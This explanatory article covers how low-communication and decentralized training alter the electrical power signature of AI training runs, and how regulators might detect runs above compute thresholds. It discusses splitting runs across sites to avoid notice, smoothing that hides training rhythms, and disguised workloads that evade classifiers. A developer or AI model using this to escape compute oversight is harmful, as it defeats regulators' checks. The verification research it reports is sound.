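# Low-communication and decentralized AI training and its effect on the power signature of a training run

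## What a training step is and what a power meter sees

Low-communication training is a group of methods for training one AI model on separate groups of chips that exchange results only occasionally. The best known is DiLoCo (Distributed Low-Communication training), which dates from 2023. Developers of large models usually run tens of thousands of chips, most often in one place, and the chips exchange results after every small step and wait for each other before continuing. The electricity they draw therefore rises and falls together, and somebody with the right meter might recognise a training run from that rhythm without access to the computers. The features of a power record that indicate what kind of computation is running make up its power signature. If developers can train without the common rhythm, outsiders may lose a way of noticing large training runs. How much they would lose depends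 on what they were measuring and where.

### One training step

A language model is a very long list of numbers, called parameters, which training adjusts in repeated steps. In each training step, the chips run a batch of text through the model to get predictions (the forward pass). A formula called the loss measures how far those predictions are from the actual text. The chips then work backward through the same calculation (the backward pass) to find how a small change in each parameter would affect the loss. These results, one per parameter, make up the gradient. Finally, the chips change each parameter slightly in the direction that lowers the loss (the update), and the next step starts with a new batch.

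One chip could never process enough text this way, so developers use data parallelism, which means running many copies of the model at once and giving each copy a different slice of the batch. A large model does not fit on one chip, so each copy usually spans a group of chips. A worker is a group that holds and trains one copy.

With K copies, copy k computes a gradient g_k from its own slice. The chips then perform an all-reduce, an exchange that leaves every copy holding the same average:

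ḡ = (g_1 + g_2 + … + g_K) / K

Each copy now applies the same update, θ_new = θ_old − η·ḡ, where θ stands for the parameters and η for the step size. (The update rules in real use also keep running averages of past gradients. This changes nothing in the argument so long as every copy keeps the same ones.)

The copies must agree because their gradients are averaged. If they all start from the same θ and their slices are equal in size, the average is exactly the gradient that one enormous chip would have computed from the whole batch. If one copy skips the exchange and updates on its own, its parameters differ from the rest, its next gradient is a slope at a different point, and the average is no longer the gradient of any single model. In synchronous training, therefore, no chip starts the next step until all have finished the exchange, so every chip waits for the slowest. Asynchronous methods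 avoid the wait but are known to worsen accuracy and convergence, according to *Power Stabilization for AI Training Datacenters* (Choukse, Warrier and colleagues, 2025), a paper by engineers at Microsoft, OpenAI and the chip maker NVIDIA.

A chip draws close to its rated maximum power while it computes, and its draw can fall close to idle while it exchanges gradients. According to Choukse and colleagues, these dips come anywhere from about a second to tens of seconds apart. Engineers overlap some of the exchange with computation, but most jobs still have a noticeable pause at the end of each step. Power also dips, less often, when the chips save a checkpoint, a copy of the training state that lets the run resume after a failure.

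### Power, energy and how often to take a reading

Power is the rate at which a machine uses electricity at a given moment, measured in watts. Energy is the total used over a period, measured in watt-hours. Consider a hypothetical site that draws 100 megawatts (MW) for a second and a half, then 40 MW for half a second, and repeats this all day. It averages 85 MW, so it uses 2,040 megawatt-hours a day. A site with a constant draw of 85 MW uses the same amount, so their daily energy totals would be identical. A power trace, which is a record of power over time, would easily distinguish the two sites if the readings came fast enough.

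To capture a cycle, a meter needs more than two readings per cycle. Most of the fluctuation in the traces that Choukse and colleagues analysed was between 0.2 and 3 cycles per second, so a meter would need more than six readings a second to cover that whole band. A slower meter that takes instantaneous readings can show a false, slower rhythm, much as a wagon wheel on film can seem to turn backwards, while one that averages over each interval flattens the rhythm. For a smooth cycle of frequency f and an averaging window of W seconds, the fraction of the swing that remains is at most 1/(πfW). The invented site repeats every two seconds (f = 0.5), so a fifteen-minute window leaves at most about one part in 1,400. A smooth 60 MW swing at that pace would appear as at most about 40 kW on a load of 85 MW.

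### Four places to read the power

The power reading closest to the computation comes from the chip's own counter. NVIDIA's data-centre chips can report their power every 1 to 100 milliseconds, but faster readings are less reliable. Choukse and colleagues considered the dependable 100-millisecond readings too slow to follow swings at 20 cycles per second, but fast enough for the slower band where most of the fluctuation lay. Because the counter measures a single chip, its trace shows the whole training step in full detail, but doesn't show how many other chips are working on the same job. Software on the machine reports the readings, so an outsider depends on the operator to share them and has to trust that they are accurate.

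A meter at the rack (the cabinet that houses the servers) measures the combined power of dozens of chips and the processors, memory, network equipment and fans around them, so its reading doesn't show what any single chip draws. In the server that Choukse and colleagues break down by component, the AI chips account for more than half of the provisioned power, and the large remainder need not follow the same rhythm. Spikes of around 50 milliseconds in which a chip exceeds its rated power don't normally show up in the reading either, because the rack's power supplies absorb them before they get further upstream.

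The building meter measures the combined power of all the racks, the cooling, the conversion losses and any other work running in the building. When a single synchronous run fills most of the building, the swings of its racks add up, and the total can change by tens of megawatts. In a building that serves hundreds of customers, one customer's run may be only a ripple on a large, fluctuating load, and the ripple can't be traced to a particular set of racks from the meter reading alone.

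A meter at the grid connection may measure the combined draw of several buildings, minus whatever the site's own batteries or generators supply. Storage on the site's side of the connection can make the draw from the grid much smoother than the draw of the chips. Utilities typically compare planned and actual use over intervals of 5 to 15 minutes, and as the arithmetic above indicates, averaging over intervals that long removes almost all of a two-second rhythm. A fast instrument at the connection should still be able to record the swings. Choukse and colleagues treat the swings of large synchronous jobs as visible at grid level, and utilities also set tolerances for fluctuations shorter than a second, because rapid swings can make lights flicker and excite damaging vibrations in turbines.

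### Why anyone would look: rules that start at a compute threshold

Interest in recognising training from outside comes largely from laws that apply above a compute threshold, which is a set amount of training computation. The threshold is counted in floating-point operations (FLOP), which are single arithmetic operations such as an addition or a multiplication. Lawmakers use training computation as a rough proxy for how capable, and so how risky, a model will be.

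The European Union's AI Act places extra duties on general-purpose models with "systemic risk". A model is classed as having systemic risk if it has high-impact capabilities, which the law presumes once its training has used more than 10^25 FLOP. The European Commission can change this threshold, but it was still 10^25 FLOP in the consolidated text of 27 July 2026, reproduced in the AI Act Service Desk's *Article 51*. That summer's Digital Omnibus amended other parts of the Act but not this article. Since 2 August 2026, the Commission has been able to evaluate models, restrict their access to the market and fine providers up to 3% of global turnover or €15 million, according to *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026).

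California's threshold is ten times higher, at 10^26 operations. SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act of September 2025, covers models whose training used more than that, counting any later fine-tuning or reinforcement learning by the developer. The statute's text, AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), requires developers above the threshold to report critical safety incidents and publish a transparency report with each new model they deploy. Those with annual revenues over $500 million must also publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risk.

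SB 53 also remains in effect. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026), published by the Carnegie Endowment in November, discusses how California should implement it and notes that New York and Illinois have followed with similar frameworks. Congress could still override state rules, but at the start of December 2026 it was still debating whether to, according to *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (Keith, 2026). The pending federal FRONTIER Act would in any case use the same threshold of 10^26 operations, according to *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (Broadband Breakfast, 2026).

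Both thresholds are set in operations, which an electricity meter can't count. Only the developer is sure to have the figure. SB 53 requires California's Department of Technology to review the law's definitions by 1 January 2027 and every year after that, and to aim for definitions that people other than the developer can verify. Electricity use is a natural candidate for an outside check because training at this scale takes a great deal of it. Such a check would have to establish whether the chips are training a model, running a finished one for its users, or doing something else (workload classification), and roughly how much computation has gone into the run.

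Splitting a run makes both jobs harder. Kryś, Sharma and Egan (2025), in *Distributed and Decentralised Training*, warn of "compute structuring", in which a developer divides one run into smaller parallel workloads at different cloud providers to avoid a regulator's notice. They think low-communication methods make this much more feasible, but are unsure how likely anyone is to try it.

### Many sites, or many owners

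Policy discussions often conflate two different ways of distributing a training run. Kryś and colleagues separate them by asking how many parties contribute chips and how many places the chips are in. In conventional training, one party uses chips in one place; their example is xAI's Grok 3. In multi-site training, one developer combines several data centres that it owns or rents, as OpenAI did for GPT-4.5. In decentralized training, independent contributors in many places pool their machines over the internet, as they did for INTELLECT-1, a model organised by the start-up Prime Intellect. Kryś and colleagues had no example of the remaining combination, many parties with their chips in one place.

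Kryś and colleagues call multi-site training "distributed", a word engineers have long used for any training on more than one chip. They reserve "decentralised" for runs with no central coordinator, which is stricter than common usage. A run doesn't qualify if all its model updates pass through one server, or if one organisation assigns the work and monitors the machines. As of 2025, they knew of no training protocol that fully avoided both. INTELLECT-1 counts as decentralized in the common sense because of who supplied its chips.

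Multi-site and decentralized training also have different motives. Multi-site training is largely a response to the shortage of electricity in any one place. Kryś and colleagues put the largest runs of 2025 well above 100 MW and cite projections of 5,000 MW or more by 2030. The builders of decentralized systems mostly want an alternative to the large companies. For someone reading a meter, the number of owners matters less than the number of sites and the size of the load at each.

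### Four features that can come apart

A conventional training run at one site has four features that an observer could use, and changing the training method can remove one of them and leave the others.

The rhythm within a worker is the rise and fall in power as one group of chips goes through its steps. A worker that contacts the other workers only once in several hundred steps still takes those steps, and if it has many chips, they still have to exchange results with each other.

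Phase alignment is how closely workers match in when they reach the high and low parts of a step. Suppose each of N workers produces a smooth swing in power draw of size a, all at the same frequency. If the workers are perfectly aligned, the swings add up to N·a. If their timings are random and independent, the swings partly cancel, and the combined swing is typically about √N·a. For a hundred workers, that is 10a instead of 100a, even though each worker's swing and the average load are unchanged.

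A building's power meter measures the combined draw of only the machines at that site. If a training run were split across ten data centres in ten regions, each building's meter would show a separate, smaller swing, even if all ten ran in perfect step. If the data centres share a grid, the swings may combine further upstream.

Total energy depends on how much computation the run needs and how efficiently the chips do it. Suppose a chip performs 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second and draws 1.4 kilowatts, including its share of servers and cooling (round figures, about right for NVIDIA's H100). Reaching 10^26 operations then takes some 69 million chip-hours and 97 gigawatt-hours. A developer could use 100,000 chips for 29 days, drawing 140 MW, or 20,000 chips for 145 days, drawing 28 MW. Low-communication training changes how developers can use their chips, but Kryś and colleagues stress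 that this does not imply they need less computation. The chips therefore still use the energy wherever they are, though a data centre that spends the same months answering users' questions can use just as much.

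## The power rhythm of synchronous training at one site

The NVIDIA H100 has a rated power of 700 watts and draws about 100 watts when idle. In a synchronous run, its draw can fall from the rated power most of the way to the idle level within milliseconds when the all-reduce begins. Tens of thousands of chips do this at once because they run in lockstep.

### How large the swing gets

Chaudhary, Tiwari and colleagues (2026), in *A Pre-Dispatch Resonance Safety Criterion for AI Training Clusters*, write the swing of a whole run, measured where the grid supplies it, as

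ΔP = N · (P_max − P_idle) / η

Here N is the number of chips, P_max and P_idle are a chip's rated and idle power, and η is the share of incoming power that reaches the chips after conversion losses. The swing is proportional to the number of chips. With η at 0.9, each H100 adds 667 watts to the swing, and 100,000 of them add 66.7 MW.

This is an upper limit, because real chips stay somewhat above idle during the exchange, and steps vary a little in length, which blurs the rhythm. Researchers make quite different assumptions about how far the power falls. *EasyRider* (Jensen, Wilkins and colleagues, 2026), a Stanford paper on power supplies for racks, uses a drop of 80%, which takes a job on 50,000 chips from 35 MW to 7 MW. *Wide-Area Power System Oscillations from Large-Scale AI Workloads* (Ko and Zhu, 2025) uses an average drop of 30%, taken from earlier published measurements. For 100,000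 H100s, that would mean a swing of about 23 MW. Both assumptions could be right for different jobs, since the size of the drop depends on how much of the exchange the engineers manage to overlap with computation.

The share of the step that the chips spend computing, d, also affects how strongly the rhythm stands out. Any repeating pattern is a sum of smooth waves, one at the pattern's own frequency (the fundamental) and others at two, three, four times that frequency (the harmonics). For a power draw that jumps between two levels, the fundamental has the amplitude

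ΔP₁ = (2ΔP/π) · sin(πd)

Chaudhary and colleagues take d = 0.8 as typical of ordinary models, which gives a swing of 24.9 MW either side of the average for their 100,000 chips. In the worst case, d = 0.5, the swing would be about 42 MW. Some mixture-of-experts models come close to this because they route each piece of text to a few specialised sub-networks, which moves more data between chips, and they spend more than half of each step communicating. At d = 0.8, the second harmonic is 81% as strong as the fundamental, so a fast enough instrument should show a training run as a row of evenly spaced frequencies, whose spacing gives the length of the step.

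### What operators have measured

Few public measurements exist. The most detailed is a trace that Choukse and colleagues published in August 2025, recorded on racks of NVIDIA's DGX-H100 servers during a large training job. It is the source of the finding that most of the fluctuation lies between 0.2 and 3 hertz (Hz, cycles per second). Jensen and colleagues tested their own equipment on what appears to be the same trace and noted that its deepest dips come about 22 seconds apart, or at 0.045 Hz. The two findings are compatible because a short, sharp dip that recurs every 22 seconds has harmonics at every multiple of 0.045 Hz, extending well into the higher band. Estimating the length of a training step from such a record requires looking at the spacing of the harmonics, because the band that holds most of the energy doesn't show it.

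That trace comes from racks, so it can't by itself show how a whole data centre's power draw varies. Choukse and colleagues say that a single data centre's draw can oscillate by tens of megawatts, citing a case study by the server maker Supermicro about Colossus, xAI's cluster of 100,000 chips.

Google's *Balance of power* (Gan and Ranganathan, 2025) reports fluctuations of tens of megawatts in the total power draw of Google clusters dedicated to synchronous training. The changes were almost instantaneous, came as often as every few seconds, and could continue for weeks or months. In an ordinary Google data centre, tens of thousands of unrelated jobs share the machines, and their fluctuations mostly cancel out. A chart that Google showed at an industry meeting in 2025 puts the fluctuation at 1.5 MW for an ordinary cloud data centre and 15 MW for an AI data centre, according to *AI Training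 Load Fluctuations at Gigawatt-scale* (Eliahou Ontiveros, Patel and Pandey, 2025).

Meta's engineers also reported power jumps on the order of tens of megawatts in their paper on the Llama 3 models, which Eliahou Ontiveros and colleagues quote. The cluster had 24,000 H100s. By the formula above, the chips could account for at most 16 MW, so Meta's figure is at the upper end of what the hardware allows, though the servers around the chips also contribute. The figures from Google, Meta and xAI are all consistent with the formula, which is some reassurance because none of the three has released the underlying data.

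### Four time scales, and where each one shows

The end-of-step dip is one of several changes in power during a run. *Forced Oscillations in Power Systems Induced by Data Centers Hosting AI Workloads* (2026) reports that the load can also flicker at 5 to 30 Hz within the high-power part of a step, as the chips alternate between heavy matrix multiplication and lighter work. Checkpoints, faults and stalled exchanges change the power at intervals of minutes, often unpredictably, according to Jensen and colleagues. Large, isolated changes occur when a job starts, crashes, resumes or ends. The table shows how far away each kind of change can be detected, assuming one run that fills the site, no smoothing equipment, and meters that take many readings a second.

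| Event | Timing | Chip | Rack | Building | Grid connection |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Changes within a step | Several to hundreds a second | Partly; dependable readings come only every 100 ms | The slower part; power supplies absorb the briefest spikes | Weaker | Weak or absent |
| End-of-step exchange | Every second to tens of seconds | Clear | Clear | Clear | Clear |
| Checkpoints and stalls | Every few minutes, irregular | Clear | Clear | Clear | Clear |
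| Starts, failures, restarts, end of job | Irregular | Clear | Clear | Clear | Clear |

The fastest power swings shrink when the power of many chips is added together, partly because the chips aren't perfectly synchronized. At a 150 MW Meta site with 83,000 of NVIDIA's newer GB200 chips, Ardestani, Piga and colleagues (2026), in *Provisioning to Runtime Optimization of a 100 MW-Scale AI Cluster*, found that chips and racks reach their peaks some milliseconds apart even in synchronous training. If these offsets follow a bell curve with a standard deviation σ of 5 milliseconds, the fraction of a swing at frequency f that remains in the total is exp(−(2πfσ)²/2). Practically all of a swing remains at 0.5 Hz, where it repeats every two seconds, compared with 82% at 20 Hz and less than 1% at 100 Hz.

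The building's other equipment does not hide that rhythm either. Chaudhary and colleagues put power fluctuations from cooling systems below 0.1 Hz and those from power converters above 10 Hz, which leaves fairly little fluctuation in between. The site's layout can matter more. Meta's 150 MW site has five buildings of about 30 MW each. If one run used the whole site, each building's meter would record roughly a fifth of the swing, and only a meter upstream of all five would record all of it.

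Ordinary monitoring is much slower than the monitoring assumed in the table. The power supplies in Meta's racks average their readings over one second, and the logging system collects a value every few seconds. For a two-second training step, the averaging leaves about 64% of a smooth swing, but values several seconds apart can't trace the cycle. Ardestani and colleagues considered using this monitoring to trigger their power-smoothing software and found it too slow. So an operator willing to show an inspector its training rhythm might not have a record of it, and would then have to install faster instruments or read the chips' own counters.

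Only the bottom row of the table is reliably visible in the fifteen-minute data that utilities use for planning. If a checkpoint cuts a run's power by 80% for 30 seconds, the fifteen-minute average falls by less than 3%. A ten-minute outage lowers it by more than half. Data this coarse can show that a very large load stopped and restarted all at once, which hints at a training run, but a factory or any other large computing job can produce the same pattern.

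### What the swings do to the grid

Transmission lines couple distant power stations, so the grid behaves somewhat like weights joined by springs. It has natural frequencies, called modes, at which groups of generators swing against one another. Chaudhary and colleagues put the modes between whole regions at 0.1 to 0.7 Hz. Neighbouring power stations can oscillate against each other at about 1 to 2.5 Hz, according to Choukse and colleagues, and the shafts of large turbines have twisting modes from about 7 Hz upward. The rhythm of training overlaps the first two ranges. If a load rises and falls at the frequency of a weakly damped mode (one that dies away slowly after a disturbance), each cycle adds to the last and the oscillation grows much larger than the load swings that cause it.

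A faulty power plant in Florida set off a similar chain of events in January 2019, when it pulsed by 200 MW at 0.25 Hz for 18 minutes. Chaudhary and colleagues note that the oscillation was still 50 MW when it reached New England. Instruments far from a training site can therefore pick up a strong rhythm at the right frequency, but that doesn't mean they can trace it to a particular building.

Ko and Zhu modelled how many large data centres would affect two standard test grids. They had no access to operators' traces, so they generated artificial ones. Each run had a base frequency between 0.5 and 1.5 Hz, steps that varied in length by about 10%, a high-power phase filling 55 to 80% of the step, and an average drop in power of 30% between phases. One dominant run accounted for 90% of each site's AI load, and smaller training and fine-tuning jobs made up the rest. They added seven 1,000 MW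 data centres, making up 11.5% of the total load, to a model of the western North American grid and had a fifth of each site's demand follow the artificial trace.

The grid's frequency swung by up to about 0.2 Hz from peak to trough. Jensen and colleagues give 59.9 to 60.1 Hz as the permitted range in the United States, so a swing that size would span the whole range. When Ko and Zhu halved the inertia of the generators (the momentum of their spinning mass, which resists changes in frequency), the swing exceeded 0.4 Hz. With reduced inertia and data centres three times the size, it reached about 0.5 Hz. However, the match between the training rhythm and the grid's own oscillation mode near 1 Hz mattered more than inertia. Replacing seven generators with renewable sources lowered inertia even further, but the oscillation was smaller than in the base case because the change also removed the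 mode that the training rhythm had been exciting.

Other variations bear on how recognisable the rhythm is. The oscillation was stronger when all the runs kept close to 1 Hz than when their frequencies were spread out, and stronger with fewer, larger sites. Scattering the data centres across the grid also strengthened it, contrary to what Ko and Zhu expected, because scattered sites excited modes that a single cluster had missed. When the dominant run's share fell from 90% to 60%, the peak near 1 Hz shrank and faster components grew. In the base case, the grid's frequency followed the data centres' demand fairly closely at around 1 Hz, with a coherence (a measure of similarity at a given frequency, from 0 to 1) above 0.6.

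The absolute sizes of the swings are not fully reliable. The test grid already had unstable modes before Ko and Zhu applied the training rhythm, including one at 1.06 Hz, in the middle of the range they chose for the training runs. Choukse and colleagues cite a 2019 study that found that most dominant modes on the real North American grids are highly damped. The largest swing was about 0.1 Hz on Ko and Zhu's second test grid, a model of the north-east whose unstable modes were mostly at much lower frequencies. Researchers at Amazon and Meta reviewed the artificial traces and found them consistent with their experience, which supports the shape of the load but not the grid's response to it.

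Chaudhary and colleagues calculated how many chips a grid could tolerate. In their model of New England, which has one regional mode at 0.6 Hz, the worst length for a training step is 1.67 seconds. At that length, and with light damping, 66,900 H100s would be enough to push the local frequency 0.05 Hz off its normal value. With somewhat better damping the limit is 111,500 chips, and for a step of 2 seconds it rises to 423,500. Their formula for the transmission line between the two regions implies that 100,000 chips in exact resonance would make the power on it swing by about 266 MW either side of the average, over ten times the fundamental that the data centre supplies. This is again a calculation for a simplified grid, and no one has reported a resonance on that scale from a training run, but it does give grid operators a reason to want to remove the rhythm.

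### Smoothing for the grid's sake

Operators now have three broad kinds of remedy: software that keeps the chips busy during pauses, chip settings that limit how far and how fast power can fall, and batteries or capacitors in the racks or elsewhere on the site. Operators adopted these to protect equipment and meet utilities' conditions, but the remedies affect the power signature in the same way as deliberate concealment would.

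Several of the largest operators use at least one method of smoothing these power swings. Google's method, which adjusts the work of its own chips, nearly halved the fluctuation in a test with less than 1% loss of performance, according to Gan and Ranganathan. Meta tried software smoothing on a cluster that spans a whole data-centre region, and Ardestani and colleagues report that the training pulses disappeared from the power record with an overhead of less than 3%. Eliahou Ontiveros and colleagues describe large Tesla batteries at xAI's Colossus. NVIDIA builds smoothing features into its GB200 chips, and its GB300 racks add about 65 joules of energy storage per chip, according to *A Theory of Probabilistic Power Provisioning for Data Centers* (2026). That is enough to cover a one-kilowatt swing for 65 milliseconds. The storage alone therefore can't fill a half-second dip, and the chip's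 power limits have to smooth the remainder.

There seems to be no published count of how many large clusters smooth their load, and grid authorities evidently don't consider the problem solved. On 4 May 2026 the North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC), which sets reliability standards for the continent's grids, issued an alert on computing loads. It had observed sudden drops in load and "significant oscillations that occur in seconds" (NERC, *Large Loads Action Plan Q2 2026 Update*, 2026). The alert set out seven actions for grid companies but no penalties for failing to take them, according to Morgan Lewis' *NERC Alert Moves Data Centers from Emerging Risks to Planning Obligations* (2026). Firmer rules may follow. In November, NERC and PJM, a large grid operator in the eastern United States, each sent federal regulators proposals on computing loads, according to Patel's *NERC,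 PJM Advance Computational Load Reliability Requirements* (2026). The May alert also covers instrumentation, so grid companies could end up with more fast recorders near data centres at a time when there are fewer load swings to record.

How much rhythm is left depends on the remedy. The GB200's settings can keep a chip's power from falling below 90% of its rating but still allow brief peaks of 110%, so Choukse and colleagues estimate that fluctuations of 20% of rated power can remain. They also calculate that the 90% floor would have raised the energy use of their measured job by 10.5%, which would make the run slightly more conspicuous to anyone monitoring energy use. *Designing Grid-Aware Dynamic Specifications for Large Data Center Loads* (2026) points out that if smoothing acts as a linear filter, meaning that it only scales and delays each component frequency, the smoothed load repeats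 with exactly the same period as the original. Storage that simply evens out the load behaves roughly like this. It shrinks the swings, perhaps until other fluctuations hide them, but a long recording can still reveal the step length because unrelated fluctuations average out and a steady rhythm doesn't. Filler work that switches on whenever the chips fall idle isn't linear, so it isn't guaranteed to preserve the period.

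## How training is told apart from other work by its power use

A steady rhythm in a power record is a sign that a large load keeps repeating something, but computing jobs other than training, and even power equipment, can run in cycles. To identify the work, researchers nearly always record the power use of known jobs, then check which of them a new record most resembles.

### From a power trace to a label

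Operators of scientific computing centres wanted to identify programs by their power use before AI regulators did, because users sometimes ran unauthorised programs, such as cryptocurrency miners, on publicly funded machines. *Catch Me If You Can* (Copos and Peisert, 2020) presents a method developed at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory. *Recognizing HPC Workloads Based on Power Draw Signatures* (Köhler, Wenzel and colleagues, 2021) adapts it for high-performance computing (HPC) in a simpler version, whose steps are typical.

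Köhler and colleagues ran six standard benchmark programs on one server, one at a time and for about five minutes each, while meters at the wall socket took 200 power readings a second. They cut each trace into four-second windows, with a new window starting every second, and joined neighbouring windows in pairs. They then calculated a few features for each pair: the lowest, highest and average power, the spread, the energy used, and the three strongest frequencies with their strengths. Scaling the features to a common range, so that those with large values wouldn't outweigh the others, raised the accuracy from about 70% to 95%.

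To assign the labels, Köhler and colleagues used one of the simplest kinds of classifier, which gives each new example the label of the most similar example it has stored. They built it from four runs of each program and tested it on two others. Keeping the runs separate matters because two windows from the same run are often nearly identical. If one is in the training data and the other is in the test data, a classifier can score well even if it can't recognise the program in any other run.

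Researchers usually score classifiers by precision and recall. For a given label, precision is the share of the classifier's uses of the label that are correct, and recall is the share of the true cases that it finds. The F1 score combines the two:

F1 = 2 · precision · recall / (precision + recall)

Köhler and colleagues reached an F1 score of 98% on the six programs. The score fell to 85% when they used a second version of the programs and also varied how many processes ran in parallel. A single program can therefore have several signatures, depending on how its user sets it up.

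Copos and Peisert had a harder task because their one sensor measured a whole rack of 36 servers. They used a random forest, a classifier that combines the predictions of many decision trees, each built from a random part of the data. With only one program running, it identified three of the ten programs without error, and all three drew a lot of power. It did badly on programs with an almost constant power draw, and its recall for one of these was 3%. Copos and Peisert then simulated several programs sharing the rack by adding recorded power traces together. Average accuracy fell as they added programs, but the classifier could still identify one of the high-power programs among ten others with precision and recall of about 93%.

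Neither team tested any AI work, and both tried to identify which of a few known programs was running. A regulator would need to recognise training runs in general, which differ in their models, hardware and software. The run that matters most may be unlike any the regulator has on record.

### Training and inference in large fleets

Apart from training, an AI data centre mostly does inference, which means running a finished model to answer requests. The best-known comparison of their power use is *Characterizing Power Management Opportunities for LLMs in the Cloud* (Patel, Choukse and colleagues, 2024), in which engineers at Microsoft Azure studied production clusters at a large cloud provider. The power draw of training clusters changed by up to 37.5% of their provisioned capacity (the power set aside for them) within two seconds, while that of inference clusters changed by at most 9%.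 The readings covered whole rows of racks and came two seconds apart, so they could miss swings that began and ended between readings.

Training clusters also peaked higher, at 97% of capacity compared with 79%. The 97% figure is less settled than the difference in swings, because an earlier version of the study, Patel, Choukse and colleagues' *POLCA* (2023), put the training peak at about 90%.

The power use of a single server doing inference is fairly uneven. When a request arrives, the chips process all of its text in parallel, and their power can briefly exceed its rated maximum. They then generate the answer one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, at a lower and steadier power. According to Patel and colleagues, the spike generally lasts less than a second. But users send their requests at different times, so the spikes on different servers don't coincide and mostly cancel out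 in the total. The 37.5% and 9% figures therefore mainly measure how closely the power use of many chips rises and falls together, and little can be inferred from them about any one chip.

Newer server measurements support this reading. *Measurement of Generative AI Workload Power Profiles* (2026) reports pronounced, rapid changes in power for both training and inference, which vary widely with the type of model and the number of servers. Power followed customers' daily, weekly and seasonal habits only in a simulation of a whole facility.

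Power use also varies between training jobs. When Patel and colleagues fine-tuned three models on a server with eight chips, power at the end of each step fell to 75% of the rated maximum for one model, 50% for another and 20% for the third. A rule based on dips of a fixed depth would miss some of these jobs.

Slow readings reverse the contrast between training and inference. *AI Data Centers Meet Electrical Grids* (2026) describes training as a fairly constant industrial load when viewed hour by hour, because it keeps thousands of chips busy for days or months. Inference follows its users' daily cycle, according to *From Barrier to Bridge* (2026). An hourly record that stays flat day and night therefore hints at training, but only weakly, because Patel and colleagues measured only interactive services, and a company can also run inference at full power around the clock to process a long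 queue of documents.

### Features that need a rhythm and features that don't

One way to test whether a feature depends on rhythm is to shuffle the readings in a trace into random order and calculate the feature again. The strongest frequency changes, but the average power and total energy stay the same, which shows that neither depends on when the highs and lows came.

Autocorrelation is the other common measure of rhythm. It compares a trace with a copy of itself shifted by k readings:

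r(k) = Σ (P_t − P̄)(P_{t+k} − P̄) / Σ (P_t − P̄)²

Here P_t is the power at reading t and P̄ is the average. If a trace repeats every two seconds, r is close to 1 at a shift of two seconds and negative at a shift of one second. For random noise, r is close to zero at every shift.

Some features depend on the order of the readings but not on repetition. One example is the largest jump within two seconds, which a single sudden stop can produce.

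| Feature | Needs a repeating pattern? | Can an outside power meter supply it? |
|---|---|---|
| Strongest frequencies | Yes | Yes, if its readings are fast enough |
| Autocorrelation at the length of a cycle | Yes | Yes, if its readings are fast enough |
| Largest change within a few seconds | No, but many chips must change together | Yes |
| Spread of the readings | No, though a strong rhythm increases it | Yes |
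| Average power | No | Yes |
| Cumulative energy | No | Yes, even with slow readings |
| Growth and levelling-off of memory use | No | No |
| Relation of power to memory use | No | No |

Measuring the features in the last two rows requires access to the chip's counters, which an observer outside the building doesn't have. These features are among those that should matter most if the rhythm weakens.

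### A classifier that uses the chips' own counters

*Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry* (Rahman and Tajdari, 2026) is the most thorough published test on AI chips, and it uses both groups of features. Once a second, Rahman and Tajdari recorded nine counters that NVIDIA chips provide without slowing down. The counters measure the chip's power, its temperature, how busy its processors and memory are, how much memory is in use, two clock speeds, and the data sent and received over its link to the rest of the server. None of them exposes the model, the data or the code, which makes the method easier for a cloud provider's customers to accept.

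The study included 1,404 runs on nine chip models, from a laptop card to NVIDIA's B200. Of these, 867 were training, 352 were inference, and 185 were other work such as scientific simulation, cryptocurrency mining and video rendering. The runs took about 65 hours in total, an average of under three minutes each.

Rahman and Tajdari calculated 166 features from each window of readings. Of these, 117 are ordinary statistics such as the average, the spread and the highest value, with 13 for each counter. Another 15 are autocorrelations of power, processor use and memory use at shifts of 1 to 20 seconds. The rest include the strength of slow cycles in the power, the relation between power and processor use, the growth of memory use, and the share of time the chip is idle. The classifier is a random forest of 400 trees. They tested it by dividing the runs into five groups and training on four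 at a time, keeping all the windows of a run in the same group.

With 30-second windows, the classifier correctly identified whether a chip was training in 98.2% of cases, with 98.9% recall and 97.4% precision. Five-second windows did almost as well. When Rahman and Tajdari tested the classifier on a chip model left out of its training data, accuracy was at least 99.4% on undisguised work. But a classifier trained only on a consumer card often scored below 50% on data-centre chips, so a regulator would need recordings from a representative range of hardware.

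The classifier wrongly flagged 3.1% of the windows without training, which matters more when training is rare. Suppose that 100 windows in 10,000 contain training. The classifier would flag 99 of these and about 300 of the other 9,900, so three out of four alarms would be false. An inspector could wait for repeated alarms from the same chips, but that helps less if one unusual workload keeps causing the same mistake.

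The classifier detected training spread over several chips at least 99.6% of the time. Rahman and Tajdari attribute this to the distinctive traffic between the chips, including over NVLink, the fast connection inside a server. None of their nine counters measures NVLink traffic, so any trace of it must have reached the classifier indirectly, perhaps through power or processor use. Workloads that the researchers had disguised were harder to detect. Accuracy was between 43% and 87% on the most difficult ones that the classifier had not encountered before.

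#### How much it depends on rhythm

Rahman and Tajdari propose a two-stage version for practical use. The first stage uses all the features to decide whether the chip is doing AI work. The second separates training from inference, and here they removed the features that describe absolute levels, such as average power and total memory. They describe the remaining features as shape, periodicity and autocorrelation. So the choice between training and inference, which matters most to a regulator, depends largely on how the readings vary over time.

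A separate test on an H100 gave good reason for the change. It measured how many arithmetic operations a workload performs for each byte it moves to or from memory. Of 286 set-ups that involved no training, 101 fell within the range typical of training. Inference can evidently load a chip as heavily as training does, so average levels can't reliably separate the two.

The second stage may not need the once-a-second rhythm of a large synchronous run. The classifier uses one reading a second, which is too few to capture a cycle shorter than two seconds. Its periodicity features must therefore reflect either slower cycles or the false slow rhythm that appears when readings are too far apart. "Shape" also covers statistics such as skew, which don't depend on the order of the readings. Rahman and Tajdari didn't publish a test with the periodic features removed, so it is unknown how much rhythm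 contributes to the 98.2%.

They expect energy features to become more important because training can't avoid doing more computation than inference. The backward pass takes about twice as much computation as the forward pass, so training on a piece of text takes about three times as much as running it through the model. This ratio holds for a fixed amount of text, but a power meter doesn't measure how much text a chip processes. A chip that does only inference can use as much energy as one that is training by processing more text in the same time. The energy total would be informative if an inspector also knew how many requests the chips had answered.

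#### What the result doesn't cover

Every reading came from a run on a single machine, with at most eight data-centre chips working together. A large training run uses thousands of such machines. Rahman and Tajdari expect the heavier communication to make such a run easier to recognise, but they haven't tested this. Their inference runs didn't include serving many users at once, which is what most inference chips do. Because an operator could falsify the readings, the method would need chips with protected counters.

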